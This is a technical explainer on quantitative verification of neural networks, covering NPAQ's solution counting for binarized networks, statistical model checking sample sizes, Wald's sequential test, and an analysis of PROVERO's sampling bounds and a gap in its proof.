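# Statistical Model Checking of Neural Networks and the NPAQ Tool

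## What does it mean to verify a network quantitatively?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule. Classical verification determines whether any input breaks the rule, while quantitative verification measures how many inputs, or what fraction of them, break it. The exact number is usually too hard to compute, so practical methods estimate it, with a bound on the error and on the probability that the error exceeds that bound.

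There are two ways to verify a network quantitatively. Statistical model checking runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and applies a statistical test to the results. Solution counting translates the network and the rule being checked into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), a solution-counting tool for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1.

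### Three questions about one image

The project page *NPAQ* describes networks trained on 10 by 10 pixel versions of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. If each pixel is either black or white, an image is a string of 100 bits, and a classifier is a function from the $2^{100}$ possible strings, about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$, to ten labels.

Now pick one picture that the network correctly labels "7", and consider every picture that differs from it in at most two pixels. There are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 of them, the original included. An engineer could ask:

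- Does any of the 5,051 get a label other than "7"?
- How many of them do?
- Is the share that do below 1%?

If 40 of the 5,051 pictures fool the network, the answers are yes, 40, and yes (about 0.8%). A laptop can try all 5,051. The number of pictures grows to 79 million if up to five pixels can change, and to 19 trillion if up to ten can.

All three questions concern the same property, a yes-or-no condition on the network's inputs and outputs. In the NPAQ paper's notation, with $x_b$ for the original picture, $y_b$ for its label and $k$ for the number of pixels that may change, it reads

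$$\sum_j (x_b[j] \oplus x[j]) \le k \quad\text{and}\quad y \ne y_b,$$

where $\oplus$ yields 1 when two bits differ. The property describes the bad event here, so an input that satisfies it is a failure of the network. Other properties describe good behaviour, and a reader of any published count has to check which of the two the authors counted.

Qualitative verification checks whether any input, such as a picture, can fool a network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the verifier must show that a condition holds for all inputs in a region. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, and the condition holds if it proves that none exists. The property is called local robustness when the region is a small neighbourhood of one input and the condition is that the label stays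 correct. Even this yes-or-no question is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), and networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for the tools.

Quantitative verification means determining how many of the inputs around a given input a network misclassifies. The threshold version is to check whether the misclassified fraction is below a limit, such as 1%. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) calls this fraction adversarial density.

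A single counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not whether bad inputs are few or many. The NPAQ paper argues that this quantity is the useful information, because training is a random process and designers claim good behaviour only with high probability, so the existence of some bad input is no surprise. One objection is that an attacker looks for the weakest spot instead of picking inputs at random, so one bad picture in 19 trillion may be enough. The 2020 paper replies that some defences average a network's output over random noise, and for those the density of bad inputs determines the outcome. This is a fair reply for those defences and for accidental faults, but it does not help much against an attacker who can search freely.

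### Binarized networks, formulas and solutions

Ordinary networks compute with real numbers, which are awkward to express in Boolean logic. A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts its weights, and the signals that pass between layers, to +1 and −1. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) showed how to train one by storing real-valued weights but using only their signs when running the network. They wanted to make computation more efficient, since bitwise operations can replace most of the arithmetic, and they lost little accuracy on easy tasks. Their better MNIST network had a test error of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for the best network without binarization in their comparison. BNNs also suit verification because they are functions on bit vectors. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017)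 used this property to write a BNN as a Boolean formula, the first exact encoding of its kind for a deep network. They used the formula to answer the qualitative question of whether any perturbation fools the network. For a network with five fully connected layers, they could either find such a perturbation or prove that none existed for up to 95% of the images they tried.

The formulas in question are in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a CNF formula is an AND of clauses. A small example with three variables is

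$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land x_3 .$$

It has two clauses, and an assignment of 0 or 1 to each variable has to make both of them true.

A SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies a formula. Given the formula above, it might return $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1, x_3 = 1$ and stop. With the extra clause $\lnot x_3$, it would report that no solution exists. SAT solvers suit qualitative verification because, if the formula describes a network together with a bad event, a solution is a counterexample and the absence of solutions proves safety.

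Model counting finds how many solutions a formula has. The three variables in the example have eight possible assignments. The clause $x_3$ leaves four of them, and $x_1 \lor x_2$ removes the one in which both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0, leaving 011, 101 and 111. The formula describes a toy network from the NPAQ paper, which has three inputs and outputs 1 on exactly those three assignments. An altered copy of the network in the same paper outputs 1 only on 101 and 111. A SAT solver checking whether the output can ever be 1 returns "satisfiable" for both networks, but the counts are different, 3 for the original and 2 for the altered copy.

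Counting solutions by hand or by listing them becomes impractical long before 100 variables, and computer scientists widely believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. Recent theory has not changed this in practice. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that counts the solutions of formulas with three literals per clause in less than exponential time, and OpenAI announced an algorithm with the same kind of bound that October. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer.

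NPAQ puts these pieces together. For a network $f$ and a property $P$ it forms the specification

$$\varphi(x, y) = (y = f(x)) \land P(x, y),$$

translates it into CNF, and estimates the size of the set $R(\varphi)$ of satisfying assignments. An input $x$ fixes the output $y$, so each member of $R(\varphi)$ corresponds to exactly one input. The translation also adds helper variables, which the counter has to ignore.

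### Two meanings of "model"

The word "model" is confusing in this literature because it has three meanings. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) explains that in logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that makes the formula true. Model counting takes its name from this meaning. In model checking, the model is a description of the system being verified. Machine-learning researchers use the word for the network. A neural network can therefore be the model in statistical model checking, but in model counting the models are the solutions of the formula that encodes the network.

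Statistical model checking began with systems that behave randomly, such as queues or communication protocols. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposed simulating such a system many times, recording whether a property held in each run, and testing the hypothesis that it holds with probability at least $\theta$. The user sets limits in advance on the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that the method only requires the ability to run the system, so it also applies when the internals are unknown or the number of states is infinite. However, the answer is never certain, and high accuracy takes a great many runs.

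Most trained networks are deterministic, so they always give the same picture the same label. The method requires randomness, so the user chooses a probability distribution over inputs and samples from it. A "run" is then one evaluation of the network on one sampled input.

NPAQ does not do this, so it is not statistical model checking in the strict sense. Its counter instead splits the set of solutions at random into small groups, has a SAT solver list the solutions in one group, and multiplies the count by the number of groups. Both methods give a PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that the answer is within a chosen error with at least a chosen probability. That probability depends on the procedure's random choices, which are the inputs the tester draws or the way the counter splits the solutions. It is different from the probability that the network behaves well, though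 the two numbers often appear side by side.

### Two kinds of error

NPAQ's guarantee is multiplicative. The NPAQ paper defines approximate quantitative verification as a procedure that takes a specification $\varphi$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, both above 0 and at most 1, and returns a number $r$ such that

$$\Pr\left[\frac{|R(\varphi)|}{1+\varepsilon} \le r \le (1+\varepsilon)\,|R(\varphi)|\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

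*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) states the same condition for ApproxMC, the leading approximate counter. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.2$ and the true count is 1,000. In at least 80% of runs, the estimate lies between 556 (1,000/1.8) and 1,800 (1,000 × 1.8). In the remaining runs, it can be arbitrarily far off. Conversely, if the true count is unknown and a run returns an estimate of 1,000, the same interval contains the true count with at least 80% confidence.

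Sampling methods usually come with an additive guarantee. PROVERO, the tool in the 2020 paper by Baluta and colleagues, takes a threshold $\theta$, a margin $\eta$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and decides whether the true fraction $p$ of inputs with the property is below the threshold:

$$\Pr[\text{Yes} \mid p \le \theta] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \Pr[\text{No} \mid p > \theta+\eta] \ge 1-\delta .$$

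With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a network that fails on at most 10% of inputs gets a "Yes", and one that fails on more than 10.1% gets a "No", each at least 99% of the time. Between 10% and 10.1%, either answer is acceptable. Some such band is unavoidable, because distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 10.00001% would take an impractically large sample. Younes and Simmons had already used a band centred on the threshold, which they called the indifference region.

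The choice between multiplicative and additive error matters most when failures are rare. The table gives the range each guarantee permits for the estimated fraction, with a multiplicative error of $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and an additive error of 0.001.

| True fraction | Multiplicative error | Additive error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.90 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 0.001 | 0.00056 to 0.0018 | 0 to 0.002 |
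| $2^{-40}$, about $9 \times 10^{-13}$ | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0 to 0.001 |
| 0 | exactly 0 | 0 to 0.001 |

The additive guarantee is far tighter for a common event. For an event with a probability of one in a trillion, it is almost uninformative, yet that probability, roughly $2^{-40}$, can still correspond to many bad inputs. Among $2^{100}$ pictures, it amounts to about $2^{60}$ bad ones, more than a billion billion. Random testing would need about a trillion draws on average to find one. This is the NPAQ paper's main reason for counting solutions instead of sampling inputs.

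The bottom row shows how strict the multiplicative guarantee is. The estimate must be 0 if there are no solutions and above 0 if there is even one. An approximate counter's output therefore also answers the qualitative question of whether a solution exists, with the same chance of error, so approximate counting cannot be easier than SAT.

A multiplicative guarantee for a property also does not carry over to its negation. Suppose a network behaves well on 99.9% of inputs and we estimate the number of good inputs with $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The guarantee allows any estimate from 55.5% upwards, so the estimate barely constrains the failure rate. Estimating the failure rate with a multiplicative guarantee requires counting the bad inputs directly. With additive error, we can estimate either rate, since the error is the same for both.

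### From a count to a probability

Dividing a count by the number of possible inputs gives a probability. The toy network above outputs 1 on three of its eight inputs, so the probability that it outputs 1 on a random input is 3/8. In general, the probability is $|R(\varphi)| / 2^{n}$ for $n$ input bits. For a question about one neighbourhood, the divisor is the number of inputs in that neighbourhood, which is 5,051 for the "7".

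This is a probability under the uniform distribution, where every bit string is equally likely. Real inputs are not distributed this way. Nearly all of the $2^{100}$ possible pictures look like static, so a rate measured over all of them may be very different from the rate on digits that people actually write. The NPAQ paper suggests weighting the count so that likelier inputs count for more, but leaves this to future work. A sampling tool can use any distribution from which someone can draw independent inputs.

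In more recent work, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also include the input distribution in the question. They assume that the input carries Gaussian noise and ask for the probability that the output stays safe. They divide the input space into boxes and prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the answer, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. These bounds have no $\delta$ because they rest on proofs about whole boxes rather than on random samples.

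## How many random tests justify a claim about a network?

The number of random tests needed to support a claim about a network depends on the claim, not on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. For example, 459 tests can support the same claim whether there are 5,051 possible pictures or $2^{100}$.

### When every test passes

Suppose a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs and a tester draws $N$ inputs independently. All of them pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. To claim that $p$ is below some limit $p_0$, with failure probability $\delta$, the tester needs enough draws that a network at the limit would rarely get through them all:

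$$(1-p_0)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_0}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is very close to 3, so if none of $N$ random tests fails, the failure rate is probably below $3/N$. Statisticians call this the "rule of three."

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
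|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| $2^{-40}$ | 3.3 trillion | 5.1 trillion |

Passing a small number of random tests is weak evidence that a network rarely fails. If 40 of the 5,051 pictures around the "7" fool the network, 100 random tests miss all 40 about 45% of the time. The 5.1 trillion tests at the other end of the table would take 160 years at a thousand a second, so very rare failures require either sampling methods designed for them or counting.

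The formula holds only if the tester fixes $N$ in advance and accepts the result. If one test fails, a 99% claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 6,600 tests instead of 4,603. A tester who starts again after each failure, and stops at the first series of 4,603 tests without one, will eventually pass any network whose failure rate is below 100%. The draws must also be independent, so 10,000 consecutive frames of one video count as far fewer than 10,000 tests.

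### From random runs to a verification method

In *30 years of Statistical Model Checking*, Larsen and Legay trace statistical model checking to a 1991 paper by Kim Larsen and Arne Skou. It showed that hypothesis tests on random runs could decide whether statements in a probabilistic logic hold, to any desired precision. In 2002, Younes and Simmons turned this into a practical procedure for systems too complicated to analyse numerically. Their procedure checks properties of the form "with probability at least $\theta$, the system reaches a good state within time $t$", and the simulator only has to generate each run until it is clear whether the run reaches a good state in time. They also proposed starting with loose error limits and tightening them while time allows.

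They measured how many runs their test needed by repeating it 5,000 times at each of 201 values of the true probability. The average was usually small, but it rose steeply near the threshold. Most later work on sample sizes deals with that peak.

Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability instead of testing it against a threshold. Their tool, APMC, fixes the number of runs beforehand. They presented this as an advantage over Younes and Simmons's procedure, for which the number of runs cannot be predicted. One of their examples was a protocol for the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in concurrent programming. With 25 philosophers, the system has about $10^{24}$ states. APMC took 531 seconds, and PRISM, which computes the probability numerically, took 2,470 seconds. With 30 philosophers, PRISM ran out of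 memory, while APMC handled 100 philosophers in under two and a half hours.

Hérault and colleagues also considered the approach NPAQ later took. They could have translated the runs of bounded length into a propositional formula and counted its satisfying assignments, but they rejected this because no efficient algorithm for such counting was known and evaluating the property directly on random runs was simpler.

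### The Hoeffding sample size

When some tests fail, the tester needs to know how far the observed failure rate can differ from the true one. Let $X_i$ be 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and let the observed failure rate $\hat p$ be the average of the $N$ results. Deriving the standard bound takes three steps.

Take any $\lambda > 0$. The event $\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon$ is the same as $e^{\lambda\sum(X_i-p)} \ge e^{\lambda N\varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be $a$ times its mean or more: at most $1/a$ of the time. Since the tests are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of $N$ equal factors, so

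$$\Pr[\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-p)}\right)^N \le e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon + N\lambda^2/8}.$$

The second inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ makes the exponent smallest, at $-2N\varepsilon^2$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, and adding the two gives

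$$\Pr[|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon] \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the sample, while making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller adds only $\ln(100)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ tests, so high precision takes far more tests than high confidence. Hérault and colleagues could therefore use $\delta = 10^{-10}$ but settled for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They also used a looser form of the bound, $N = 4\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which at their settings requires about 949,000 runs, eight times the 119,000 that would suffice.

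Even the tight form of Hoeffding's bound requires more tests than necessary, because it has to cover every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Test results are either 0 or 1, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson interval uses that distribution's exact probabilities. With $k$ failures in $N$ tests, its upper end is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta/2$, and its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 tests and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701.

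They recommend the exact interval, and they found that many tools use worse ones. A common choice is the interval from introductory statistics, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when failures are rare. If a network fails on 0.1% of inputs, a tester who runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true failure rate more than a third of the time.

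Recomputing the interval after each test and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough is also unsound, even with exact intervals. The interval's width depends on the observed rate, so this rule tends to stop when that rate happens to be misleading. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods that statistical model checkers use to estimate probabilities. The default was sound in five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs, but in only two of the ten that let the user fix the precision.

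A sound interval also gives a sound test of whether the value is below a threshold. The tester returns "Yes" if the whole interval is below the threshold, "No" if the whole interval is above it, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Wald's sequential test

A tester who only wants to know whether a failure rate is above or below a limit doesn't need an accurate estimate of the rate. If the limit is 10%, it takes few tests to show that a network failing on 30% of inputs exceeds it. The statistician Abraham Wald used this fact in the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in 1945, and Younes and Simmons based their procedure on his test.

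The test compares two specific failure rates, $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$. After $m$ tests with $d$ failures, the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_m = \frac{(\theta+\eta)^d\,(1-\theta-\eta)^{m-d}}{\theta^d\,(1-\theta)^{m-d}}$$

shows how much more probable these results are at the higher rate than at the lower one. It is easiest to track as a running score, the logarithm of $\Lambda_m$. With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the procedure is:

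1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Draw a random input and run the network. After a failure, add $\ln(0.101/0.1) \approx 0.00995$ to the score. After a pass, subtract $\ln(0.9/0.899) \approx 0.00111$.
3. If the score has reached $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.595$, stop and answer "No", the failure rate is too high. If it has fallen to $-4.595$, stop and answer "Yes". Otherwise return to step 2.

To prove the error bound, let $A$ be the value of the ratio at which the test answers "No". Every sequence of results that produces a "No" is at least $A$ times as probable at rate $\theta+\eta$ as at rate $\theta$. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 at the higher rate, so it is at most $1/A$ at the lower rate. A symmetrical argument bounds the probability of a wrong "Yes".

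With Wald's thresholds, $A = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $B = \beta/(1-\alpha)$, the error rates could slightly exceed the intended limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Legay and Delahaye repeat an example with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, where the proof guarantees only 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulations, the observed error rates were 0.175 and 0.082, within the intended limits. With $\delta = 0.01$ the difference is negligible, and using thresholds of $1/\delta$ and $\delta$ removes it.

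Three early papers, by Younes and Simmons, Legay and Delahaye, and Larsen and Legay, print the test's stopping rule backwards. They test the hypothesis $H_0$ that a success probability is at least $p_0$ against the hypothesis $H_1$ that it is at most a smaller value $p_1$. They divide the likelihood at $p_1$ by the likelihood at $p_0$, so a large ratio favours $H_1$, but their printed rule accepts $H_0$ when the ratio is large. A program that followed this rule literally would accept $H_1$ after a long unbroken run of successes.

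The test limits the probability of accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ holds, but Younes and Simmons also express their guarantee as a limit on the reverse, the probability that $H_0$ holds once the test has accepted $H_1$. These probabilities differ greatly when good networks are scarce. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate networks meet a limit and the test errs 1% of the time. About 10 good networks pass, and so may about 10 of the 990 bad ones. Half of the "Yes" answers could then be wrong, even though the error rate for each network is only 1%.

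### How PROVERO saves samples

PROVERO, which Baluta and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2021, applies the same idea of stopping early to neural networks. It treats the network as a black box, observing only whether the property holds for each sampled input. The network may be randomized, as long as it keeps no state between runs. As before, PROVERO must output "Yes" when $p \le \theta$ and "No" when $p > \theta + \eta$, with failure probability $\delta$.

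The building block is a routine called TESTER, which takes two rates $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ and uses one batch of samples to decide whether $p$ is at most $\theta_1$ or above $\theta_2$. It compares the observed rate with a cut-off between them, at a distance $\eta_1$ above $\theta_1$ and $\eta_2$ below $\theta_2$. The sample size comes from Chernoff bounds, which are tighter than Hoeffding's when the true rate is small. In the form that Baluta and colleagues use, with $\mu$ for the true rate, they are

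$$\Pr[\hat p \ge \mu+\eta] \le e^{-N\eta^2/(3\mu)}, \qquad \Pr[\hat p \le \mu-\eta] \le e^{-N\eta^2/(2\mu)}.$$

To keep a network at rate $\theta_1$ from landing above the cut-off, TESTER needs $N \ge 3\theta_1\ln(1/\delta)/\eta_1^2$. To keep one at rate $\theta_2$ from landing below it, TESTER needs $N \ge 2\theta_2\ln(1/\delta)/\eta_2^2$. Placing the cut-off where the two requirements are equal gives

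$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The squared width of the interval is in the denominator of the sample count, so TESTER needs few samples for a wide interval. PROVERO therefore tries wide intervals first, although a single call to TESTER on the narrow interval from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta$ would be enough. A proving interval lies to the left of the threshold and has $\theta$ as its right end. TESTER has no guarantee for rates inside the interval, but it rarely answers "Yes" when $p$ is above the right end. A "Yes" is therefore good evidence that $p \le \theta$, and PROVERO stops with "Yes". A refuting interval starts at $\theta+\eta$ and extends to the right, and if TESTER answers "No" there, PROVERO stops with "No". After any other answer, PROVERO halves the interval and continues, alternating between the two sides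 until the intervals are no wider than $\eta$. It then tests $(\theta, \theta+\eta)$ itself.

Each call can go wrong, so PROVERO divides the permitted failure probability among them. Halving limits the number of calls to

$$n = 3 + \max\left(0, \log_2\frac{\theta}{\eta}\right) + \max\left(0, \log_2\frac{1-\theta-\eta}{\eta}\right),$$

and TESTER runs with failure probability $\delta/n$ each time. The proof then uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The final answer is wrong only if some call was wrong, so the total is at most $n \cdot \delta/n = \delta$. The bound needs no assumption that the errors are independent.

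The same calculation applies when a user tests many images. If each of 100 verdicts has a 1% chance of error, one may well be wrong. For all 100 to be right with 99% probability, the user can run each test at $\delta = 0.0001$, which only doubles a sample size proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, discuss a less conservative rule for independent tests, the Šidák correction, but judge the gain too small to be worth the trouble. In the PROVERO example that follows, the correction would raise the error allowance per call from 0.000514 to 0.000516.

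### The worked example

With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$ again, the formula for $n$ gives 19.5. The first six calls work out as follows.

| Call | Interval | Samples | Result that ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, proving | 0 to 0.1 | 152 | No failures |
| 2, refuting | 0.101 to 1 | 37 | More than 35.3% failures |
| 3, proving | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,110 | At most 7.3% failures |
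| 4, refuting | 0.101 to 0.551 | 96 | More than 25.6% failures |
| 5, proving | 0.075 to 0.1 | 10,291 | At most 8.8% failures |
| 6, refuting | 0.101 to 0.326 | 277 | More than 19.2% failures |

The first call is equivalent to the clean-record test but uses about twice the 72 samples that the exact formula requires. If the true failure rate is 0.3, about one run in five ends at call 2, and most of the others end at call 4. A run uses 189 samples in total if it ends at call 2, 2,395 if it ends at call 4, and 12,963 if it continues to call 6. Nearly all of these samples go to proving intervals that have almost no chance of success. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 samples for this rate.

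They compare that figure with a direct estimate, which takes $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples, or more than 55 million. On a large image classifier that needs 70.9 milliseconds per input, they estimate that this would take over 1,083 hours of GPU time, whereas 4,246 samples take five minutes. The saving is real, but the baseline is poor because its formula sets $\mu$ to 1 in the Chernoff bound, as though the network might fail on every input, and the constants in that bound are already loose.

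The paper does not include fairer baselines, but they are easy to calculate. The next table includes unpublished results, marked "calculated". These follow from the formulas already given, except for the sample size of the fixed-size exact test, which comes from a normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

| Method | True rate 0 | True rate 0.3 | Hardest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate in the PROVERO paper | 55 million | 55 million | 55 million |
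| Two-sided Hoeffding bound (calculated) | 10.6 million | 10.6 million | 10.6 million |
| Exact binomial test of fixed size (calculated) | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| PROVERO | 152 (calculated) | 4,246 (paper) | 15 million (calculated) |
| Wald's test, on average (calculated) | 4,134 | 2,100 | 1.9 million |

The Hoeffding figure allows an error of $\eta/2 = 0.0005$ on either side, as the direct estimate does. When the true rate is 0.3, the score in Wald's test rises by an average of $0.3 \times 0.00995 - 0.7 \times 0.00111 \approx 0.0022$ per sample, so it reaches 4.595 after about 2,100 samples, half of PROVERO's number. The test is slowest at a true rate of about 0.1005, where the expected gains and losses cancel. It then needs 1.9 million samples on average, and a single run can take longer.

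PROVERO is inefficient near the threshold. It uses over 7 million samples on the failed calls, then 7.5 million more on the last one. Baluta and colleagues say this worst case takes roughly as many samples as estimation. By the calculation above, it takes a little over a quarter as many as their own baseline, but a plain Hoeffding estimate would need fewer still, and an exact test of fixed size would need less than a seventh of PROVERO's total.

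PROVERO needs fewer samples than Wald's test when the failure rate is far from the threshold. Wald's test is tuned to distinguish 10% from 10.1%, so each pass changes its score very little, and a perfect network needs 4,134 passes to reach "Yes". PROVERO starts with a coarse test, which certifies the same network after 152 passes. This is a considerable advantage because its users hope to find failure rates near zero. An engineer could get most of the advantages of both methods by running one or two coarse exact tests and then Wald's test, splitting $\delta$ among them.

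### A gap in the proof

PROVERO's guarantee is only as good as the bounds behind TESTER, and one of them is not valid over the whole range in which the tool applies it. Textbooks state the upper-tail Chernoff bound as

$$\Pr[\hat p \ge (1+\gamma)\mu] \le e^{-N\mu\gamma^2/3} \quad\text{for } 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Substituting $\gamma = \eta/\mu$ gives the bound in the PROVERO paper, but only for $\eta \le \mu$. Baluta and colleagues omit this condition and state the bound for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The inequality still holds up to about $\eta = 1.8\mu$, but not in general beyond that. When failures are rare, the chance of seeing at least one in $N$ samples is about $N\mu$, which shrinks in proportion to $\mu$. The formula $e^{-N\eta^2/(3\mu)}$ shrinks exponentially as $\mu$ falls, so for small enough $\mu$ the stated bound is far too low.

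Wide refuting intervals with a small left end are exactly where this happens. Consider $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the settings that the paper uses for its main measure of robustness. The first proving interval is already no wider than $\eta$, so PROVERO skips it and starts with the refuting interval from 0.002 to 1. The number of calls is at most 12.96, which leaves each a failure probability of 0.00077. TESTER's formula then gives

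$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{0.006}+\sqrt{2}\right)^2}{0.998^2}\times 7.167 \approx 16.$$

The cut-off is at 5.4%. A single failure in 16 samples is 6.25%, so PROVERO answers "No" after one hit.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 0.001, for which the tool guarantees a "Yes" with probability at least 99%. This call goes wrong if there is at least one hit in 16 samples, which has probability $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$, or 1.7% if $N$ is rounded up to 17. That is about twenty times the error allowed for this call, and it alone exceeds the 1% limit for the whole procedure. Later refuting calls raise the total chance of a wrong "No" to about 2%. A smaller $\delta$ does not restore the guarantee. At $\delta = 0.0001$, the first call takes about 27 samples and requires two hits, which happens about 0.03% of the time, three times the limit.

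The damage is limited because the faulty bound affects only "No" answers, and a wrong "No" is a false alarm about a network that meets the limit. A wrong "Yes" occurs only if a network with a failure rate above $\theta+\eta$ produces too few failures. The lower-tail bound covers that case, and it holds without the extra condition. False alarms also become rarer as the network improves, and at a true failure rate of 0.0005 their total probability is back under 1%. In the example with $\theta = 0.1$, the first refuting interval also uses the bound outside its valid range, but at a true rate of 0.1 the exact probability of a false alarm in that call is only about 0.00065%, far below the error probability allotted to it.

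An exact binomial test fixes this flaw. Instead of using a Chernoff formula, TESTER can set its cut-off at the smallest number of failures that a network with failure rate $\theta_1$ would reach with probability at most $\delta/n$. For 16 samples and $\theta_1 = 0.002$, the probability of at least one failure is 3.2%, far above the allowance of 0.077%, while the probability of at least two is 0.047%, which is within it. So the first call should answer "No" only after at least two failures. At a true failure rate of 0.001, this lowers the probability of a false alarm from 1.6% to about 0.01%. For each interval, TESTER must also check that a network with failure rate $\theta_2$ would fall short of the cut-off with probability at most $\delta/n$, and increase $N$ if it would not. Every call then stays within its allowance, and the union-bound argument by Baluta and colleagues holds as written.

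## How can solutions be counted without listing them?

Suppose a property of 60 input bits has either one solution or none. A multiplicative guarantee requires an estimate of 0 if there is none and above 0 if there is one, so a tester who samples inputs has to draw the solution to tell the cases apart. The probability of missing it in $N$ draws is $(1-2^{-60})^N$, and reducing this to 20% takes $2^{60}\ln 5$ draws, about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$. At a million tests a second, that would take 59,000 years, compared with 37,000 years to try every input once.

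In general, the number of draws needed is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2 p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that are solutions. Sampling would be practical with $2^{40}$ solutions among $2^{60}$ inputs, because about one draw in a million would find a solution, but hopeless with the same number of solutions among $2^{100}$ inputs. A SAT solver doesn't depend on $p$ in this way, because it works on the formula and can often find a lone solution after trying only a tiny fraction of the inputs. NPAQ's counter uses this ability to estimate the number of solutions.

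### Why counting is harder than finding

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. SAT is the standard example. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist. Counting the solutions of a CNF formula is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would yield one for every problem in #P.

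Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of ANDs, such as $(x_1 \land x_2) \lor (\lnot x_2 \land x_3)$. We can satisfy it by choosing any AND that does not contain both a variable and its negation, and making all the literals in that AND true. But the negation of a CNF formula with $n$ variables and $c$ solutions is a DNF formula with $2^n - c$ solutions, so any method that counts DNF solutions exactly could also be used to count CNF solutions exactly.

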